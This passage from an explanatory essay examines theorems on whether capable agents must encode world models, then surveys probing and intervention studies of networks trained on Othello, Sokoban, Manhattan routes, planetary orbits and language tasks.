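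For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the limit is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't choose at random. For a fixed δ, the limit still falls to zero as the number of tries, N, grows, at a rate of 1/√N.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the formal language, a bet on ten tries has to list every order in which successes and failures could occur, and for 50 tries there are about 10^15 such orders. Cifuentes instead uses goals with just two alternatives, such as one success or m failures in a row. With the old heater, one success has probability 0.3, while three failures in a row have probability 0.34 and four have 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers the failures when m is 3 and the success when m is 4, so P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random and have a fixed failure rate below one half, the error of this method falls as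 (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

The original requirement covers every goal up to some depth, but an agent may do well on most goals and fail at a few. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore limits only the average failure rate over the bets and lets agents choose at random. In one version of the result, the average error is at most about 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of tries and δ̄ is the average failure rate. More tries don't reduce the 1.5δ̄ term, because an agent could be completely wrong about a few transitions and still have a good average. This limit on the average error helps explain why Richens and colleagues' method worked on agents that sometimes failed completely.

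### Agents that can't see the whole state

Cifuentes proves that the theorem for randomised agents also holds if the agent sees only part of the environment's state, or none of it. It is hard to see at first how a controller with a broken thermometer could win bets about what happens in a cold room.

The controller doesn't need to know when the room is cold, because there is no time limit and random signals will eventually switch the heater on in the cold room ten times. It only has to choose the right bet at the start, and to do this reliably it needs information about how well the heater works. As Cifuentes points out, it could achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had. He suggests that the result might no longer hold if there were a penalty for taking longer.

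The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the room's true state. Suppose the goals concern only the broken thermometer's reading, which never changes. The best policy is then the same whatever the heater does, so we can't learn anything about the heater from the policy.

Nayebi concludes that good performance on tests about observations doesn't generally let us recover the transition function when part of the state is hidden, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. This is compatible with Cifuentes's theorem because the two results use different kinds of goals. Nayebi instead proves that an agent with low average regret must keep two histories apart in memory if they call for clearly different predictions and the tests depend on those predictions often enough. The result resembles Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem but doesn't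 require an optimal agent. It shows that the agent needs certain information, but it doesn't provide a method for extracting a model.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In all these results, the environment stays the same while the goals vary. Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier studied an agent with one goal in a changing environment in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that if the agent makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes, its policy determines a causal model of the environment. Such a model includes how strongly the variables influence one another, so it predicts the effects of changing one of them.

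One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose 80 per cent of patients normally have a disease. She can't test for it and has to decide whether to give everyone a drug, which is right for patients who are ill and wrong for the others. If she gives the drug, we learn only that she should expect more than half to be ill. Now suppose there is a series of wards, in each of which a different known share q of the patients, chosen at random, has already been cured. The proportion who are ill is 0.8(1 − q), so she should stop giving the drug when q exceeds 0.375. If we didn't know the normal rate, we could calculate it from the point where she switches, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

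The proof uses switches like this one to recover the structure of the environment as well as its probabilities. Suppose the disease causes fever. If the patients have taken something that lowers their temperature, a normal temperature no longer shows that they are well. If they have taken something that cures the disease, they don't need the drug. A doctor who knew only that fever and the disease often occur together couldn't tell these two cases apart. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the general intuition that an agent that keeps getting good results despite disturbances has to take account of whatever directly affects those results, then of whatever affects those causes, and so on.

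The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent has to cope with all local interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because any knowledge that an agent needs in order to adapt to known changes is also necessary for unknown ones.
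- The best decision depends on the environment, but the decision doesn't affect the environment.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions. In one of these, a variable changes how widely the results vary but not their average, so the best decision never depends on it.

If the agent isn't optimal, weak causal links may go undetected, and the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. The third condition excludes the heated room with swapped wires, since a controller's signals change the temperature. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the theorem to such cases, because they introduced this condition mainly to simplify the proofs.

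Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose the state of the room includes both the humidity and whether there is water on the window. A controller can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action. It doesn't have to know whether the humid air causes the water or the other way round. But if someone wipes the window, the controller needs to know this to predict whether the air will become drier.

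Nayebi shows that even a perfect transition function generally can't answer counterfactual questions, which are causal questions about what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a room warms up on half of all mornings, whether or not the heater is on. The heater may make no difference on any morning, or it may warm the room on half of them and prevent it from warming on the other half. The transition function is the same in both cases. But if the heater was on and the room warmed up, it would have warmed up without the heater in the first case and not in the second.

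### What it means to encode a model

In these theorems, a policy encodes a model if we can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in this sense. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, or make any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

A large enough lookup table would satisfy the main theorem. Suppose it stores an action for every goal and history, copied from an optimal planner. For the ten bets on the old heater, it contains "off" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "on" from then on. The three "off" entries record the 0.3, but they don't affect the table's output for any other goal. If the table also gives the right actions for a route, that is because those actions were stored separately.

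The theorem therefore doesn't help us decide whether Block was right to call such a table unintelligent, because two systems with the same policy encode the same model, whatever goes on inside them. Richens and colleagues often write that a capable agent must have "learned" a model, but the information could also come from a designer, from evolution or, as in Block's footnote, from a cosmic accident. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* replies that in practice machine learning models have too little memory for such a table, but the theorem sets no limit on memory.

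Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the result in conference proceedings under the title *General agents need world models*. "Contain" describes the theorem better than "need", which suggests that the agent couldn't act without consulting a model.

This is still a great improvement on the good regulator theorem, under which even the doorstop counts as a model. The new theorem doesn't apply to the doorstop, which can't choose between bets. Richens and colleagues also contrast their result with theorems that fit beliefs and desires to an agent's behaviour. One can fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, whereas their method recovers how the environment behaves.

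### How demanding the assumptions are

The definition of a capable agent covers every goal up to a certain depth, including combinations that nobody would ever ask for. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small part of this set, with about as many goals for each transition as there are tries. An environment the size of the one in their experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 50 tries would still require about 100,000 goals. They expect other sets of tasks would also be enough, and Cifuentes's simpler goals support this.

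A more basic objection is that the bets are really questions about the transition function, so it's hardly surprising that we can work out the probabilities from an agent that answers them well. Richens and colleagues could reply that the maintenance robot also has to judge which of two plans is more likely to succeed. Many ordinary goals involve such judgements, and we can measure how well an agent achieves them without assuming anything about its beliefs. But ordinary goals may not require an agent to distinguish 17 successes in 50 tries from 18. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent that does well at the goals people give it may therefore encode only a patchy, approximate model.

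Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have a good model but fail to meet the standard because it plans badly. For example, most people know roughly how reliable their heating is, but few could choose the right bet every time.

The agent also has to choose well from its first action, before it has learned anything about the environment. The learner in the heated room doesn't know at first whether the electrician has swapped the wires, so it will lose some of the bets, even if it would work out the wiring within two minutes. "General" here means able to achieve many goals in one environment that the agent already knows how to handle. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards success across many environments that the agent doesn't know in advance, and Chollet's rewards learning new tasks quickly. An agent could do well on either measure without starting out with an encoding of any particular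 environment's transition function.

### The argument against Brooks

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because any training that produces an agent capable of many long goals also produces an implicit model. In their view, this removes a key reason for avoiding models, the difficulty of learning accurate ones. They see it as an argument for building agents with explicit models, which are easier to inspect and can make planning and learning more efficient. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long goals there.

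Brooks's principle fails for the bets. A robot that collects cans can look again whenever it needs to, but a controller can't learn by looking at the room how many of its next 50 attempts will succeed. It has to choose before it can observe the results, so it needs another source of information.

Brooks's robots, however, never had to achieve thousands of different goals on request, so the theorem doesn't imply that they contained models. Brooks also objected mainly to explicit representations that a central system consults, and a policy can encode transition probabilities without the agent representing them separately. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that an agent could be this capable without information about how its environment works, but it doesn't show that engineers have to build a model into the agent. If a sufficiently capable agent will acquire a model anyway, they could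 take that as a reason to train only for the capability.

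## Evidence for models inside trained networks

Richens and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether anything inside an agent works as a model. Researchers can investigate this directly in artificial neural networks, because they can read and change every number a network computes. They have mostly studied small networks that learned games, routes or orbits, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

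### Probing and intervention

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are the network's activations. Probing tests whether the activations contain information about some state of the world.

Suppose a neural network controls the heated room, and an engineer wants to know whether it keeps track of how the wires are connected. She records its activations on many days, half of them with swapped wires. She then trains a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict whether the wires were swapped on a given day, using only the activations. If the probe is right about days left out of its training, the activations contain information about how the wires are connected.

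This is weak evidence that the network uses the information. A probe could read the wind speed from a recorder attached to a doorstop, although the recording has no effect on the door. The probe may also calculate the information itself. In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from any activations that preserved the list of moves. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises the further problem that a probe may be able to read several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, in which case probing can't show which of them the network relies on.

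Intervention is a more direct test. On a day when the wires are normal, the engineer changes the activations so that the probe indicates swapped wires. If the network then reverses its signals, those activations affect its behavior in the way we would expect from a record of the wiring.

### The Othello network

The best-known study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

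Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules, and represented the 60 squares on which players can move only as 60 different words. After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, they trained another network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. In games that started with that move, its predictions were illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

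They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compare weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares, little better than the 27 per cent they misclassified on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small neural network misclassified only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network.

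For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, for example turning a white disc black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed the new disc. Changing a single layer wasn't enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc using activations from earlier moves. Changing every layer from the fourth to the eighth worked best.

If the network uses the board it encodes, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the changed board. In 1,000 test cases, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the changed board, so the network can't have learned the right moves from games that contained it. The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, compared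 with 2.59 for the predictions from before the change.

Later work changed the account of how the network encodes the board. The network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) therefore tested for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The encoding is linear in these categories, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations is enough to change the predicted moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for the new categories correctly classified 90.8 per cent of squares after the first layer and 99.5 per cent in the last three. The original linear probes failed because they used the wrong categories, so a failed probe is also weak evidence.

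The result also holds across different kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The Othello network predicts moves but doesn't try to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has a goal, which is to solve puzzles in the game Sokoban. The player walks around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

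The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its grid-shaped memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and the agent updates this memory three times before every move. At Sokoban, agents of this type still outperform MuZero, which plans with an explicit learned model.

They also do better if they have to wait before moving, which suggests that they use the time to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured the benefit of eight extra steps of computation. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones. But extra computation could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the networks.

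Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. The picture of the board doesn't show these future moves, and probes trained on the agent's memory predicted them far better than probes trained on the picture. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although sometimes one was missing.

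The routes in the agent's memory developed as it computed. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

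For the intervention, they built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They changed its memory of a square by adding a vector taken from the probe:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for answer k. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

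| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route. This is strong evidence that the agent has an internal plan and acts on it. Their definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, but the evidence for this is weaker, mainly individual examples in which the agent seems to reject a bad route. The probes also decode which pushes the agent will make, not a general rule for what a push does. We can infer that the agent has some information about the effects of pushing, because its plans usually work, but nobody has located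 it.

The agent's design probably helped, since its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Routes through Manhattan

A network can make almost perfect predictions and still have a badly flawed model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it stores nothing about the board.

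They propose two better tests, one for compression and one for distinction. In the compression test, a network should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the network should recognise continuations that are possible after one but not the other, even if the difference appears only many moves later.

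Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example contained only a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, another from the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score for compression and distinction.

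| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | Almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of the pairs of points it hadn't seen in training. But it usually didn't treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, they had to include impossible streets that ran over others. A map drawn from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the result.

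The flaws mattered when the networks had to take detours. When 1 per cent of the first network's turns were replaced by the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, the share fell to 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks was hardly affected at these rates.

The same tests support Li and colleagues' main result. Their network trained on random Othello games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. A second network, trained on championship games, did badly on both and failed as soon as the forced changes began. Random games and random walks include many situations that skilled players and drivers avoid, which probably explains why they lead to better models.

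### Predicting orbits without the law of force

Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network uses its supposed model when it learns something new. Any set of examples is consistent with many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some over others. If a network has learned how some part of the world works, its predictions from a few new examples should depend on the state of that part of the world.

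One of their experiments uses a line of five positions. The network first learns which sequences of steps are possible, starting from position 1. One step right ends at position 2, and so do two steps right followed by one left. The researchers then label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the network on 100 labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If x and x′ are two sequences, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and m(x) is the label the network gives it, the test measures

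$$\begin{aligned}R&=P\bigl(m(x)=m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr)\\ D&=1-P\bigl(m(x)=m(x')\mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\bigr)\end{aligned}$$

R is high if the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D is high if it can tell different states apart. Both measures are needed, because a network that labelled everything 0 would have a perfect R. Both are then rescaled so that 0 means the labels are uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D on the five positions.

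In their main experiment, they trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate. They then used a version of the test for numerical outputs, in which the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planets. The network often made similar guesses for very different states and different guesses for similar states.

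They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions for five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the search was applied to the predictions of a simple program that received the true states instead of the orbits, it found Newton's law in all five groups.

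The network therefore hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task, but it may still have had a model of orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits without knowing the law of gravity, and the network's training required no more than that.

The test results are harder to interpret for Othello. A transformer trained on legal moves scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, the trained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. The trained network had therefore learned something useful about the board that the main test did not detect. One possible reason is that the test labels whole boards at random, so two boards that differ by a single disc may get opposite labels. A network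 that stores separate facts about each square might treat such boards alike and get a low D, even if all its facts were right.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates themselves and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

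In a network that could look back over 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. In a network that saw only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better predictions.

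This shows that a small change in design can affect what a network encodes, but the evidence comes from probes, without any intervention. The force was also unusually easy to find because all the suns in these simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. To predict the third position, a network that sees just two has to estimate how far the sun will pull the planet off a straight line. If the suns had different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions wouldn't be enough to tell how strong the pull was.

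### Language models

Zhu suggests that language models may gain implicit representations of the world by learning to predict text that describes many actions and their consequences. The evidence that they use such representations consistently is mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21.

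The 2025 study included a small test of three newer models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Their predictions of the force at the other times were mostly poor. All three could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise where it applied. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

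*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models can form a model of an unfamiliar situation from their prompt and then use it. It finds that they can encode the new information in their activations without being able to apply it to a task, so probing the activations alone would have overstated their abilities. Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes use the information successfully, but not reliably.

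### Between rules of thumb and a planner

A system could predict legal moves in Othello using many separate rules of thumb, each recognising one pattern of moves. According to Vafa and colleagues, a 2024 study of a network trained on Othello found that its computations looked more like a "bag of heuristics" than a coherent model. This is still compatible with the results of Li and colleagues' intervention, because rules of thumb could work out which discs are on which squares, and other parts of the network could then use that information to find legal moves.

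Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks keep mainly the information their training requires. When they trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. Their transformer was also worse at telling apart boards with the same legal moves (D of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs). This fits Wentworth's result that the variety of a regulator's tasks determines how much it has to store.

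We can compare such systems by changing one piece of internal information and seeing how much of the behaviour changes to match. In the planner, correcting one stored fact changes every plan that depends on it, whereas in a controller with a separate rule for each situation, we would have to correct each rule. The Othello network is more like the planner when it predicts legal moves, because changing one disc in its activations leads to the right changes throughout its list of moves. The Sokoban agent is also more like the planner, at least when it chooses between routes. But neither experiment shows that the same information would guide the network in a different task, and the orbit network's failure with forces shows that we can't assume it would.

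These differences in mechanism also affect behaviour. Li and colleagues' two Othello networks looked similar when Vafa and colleagues tested them with legal moves and probes, and the Manhattan networks all gave almost perfect directions. Only tests with detours showed which networks had the better models.
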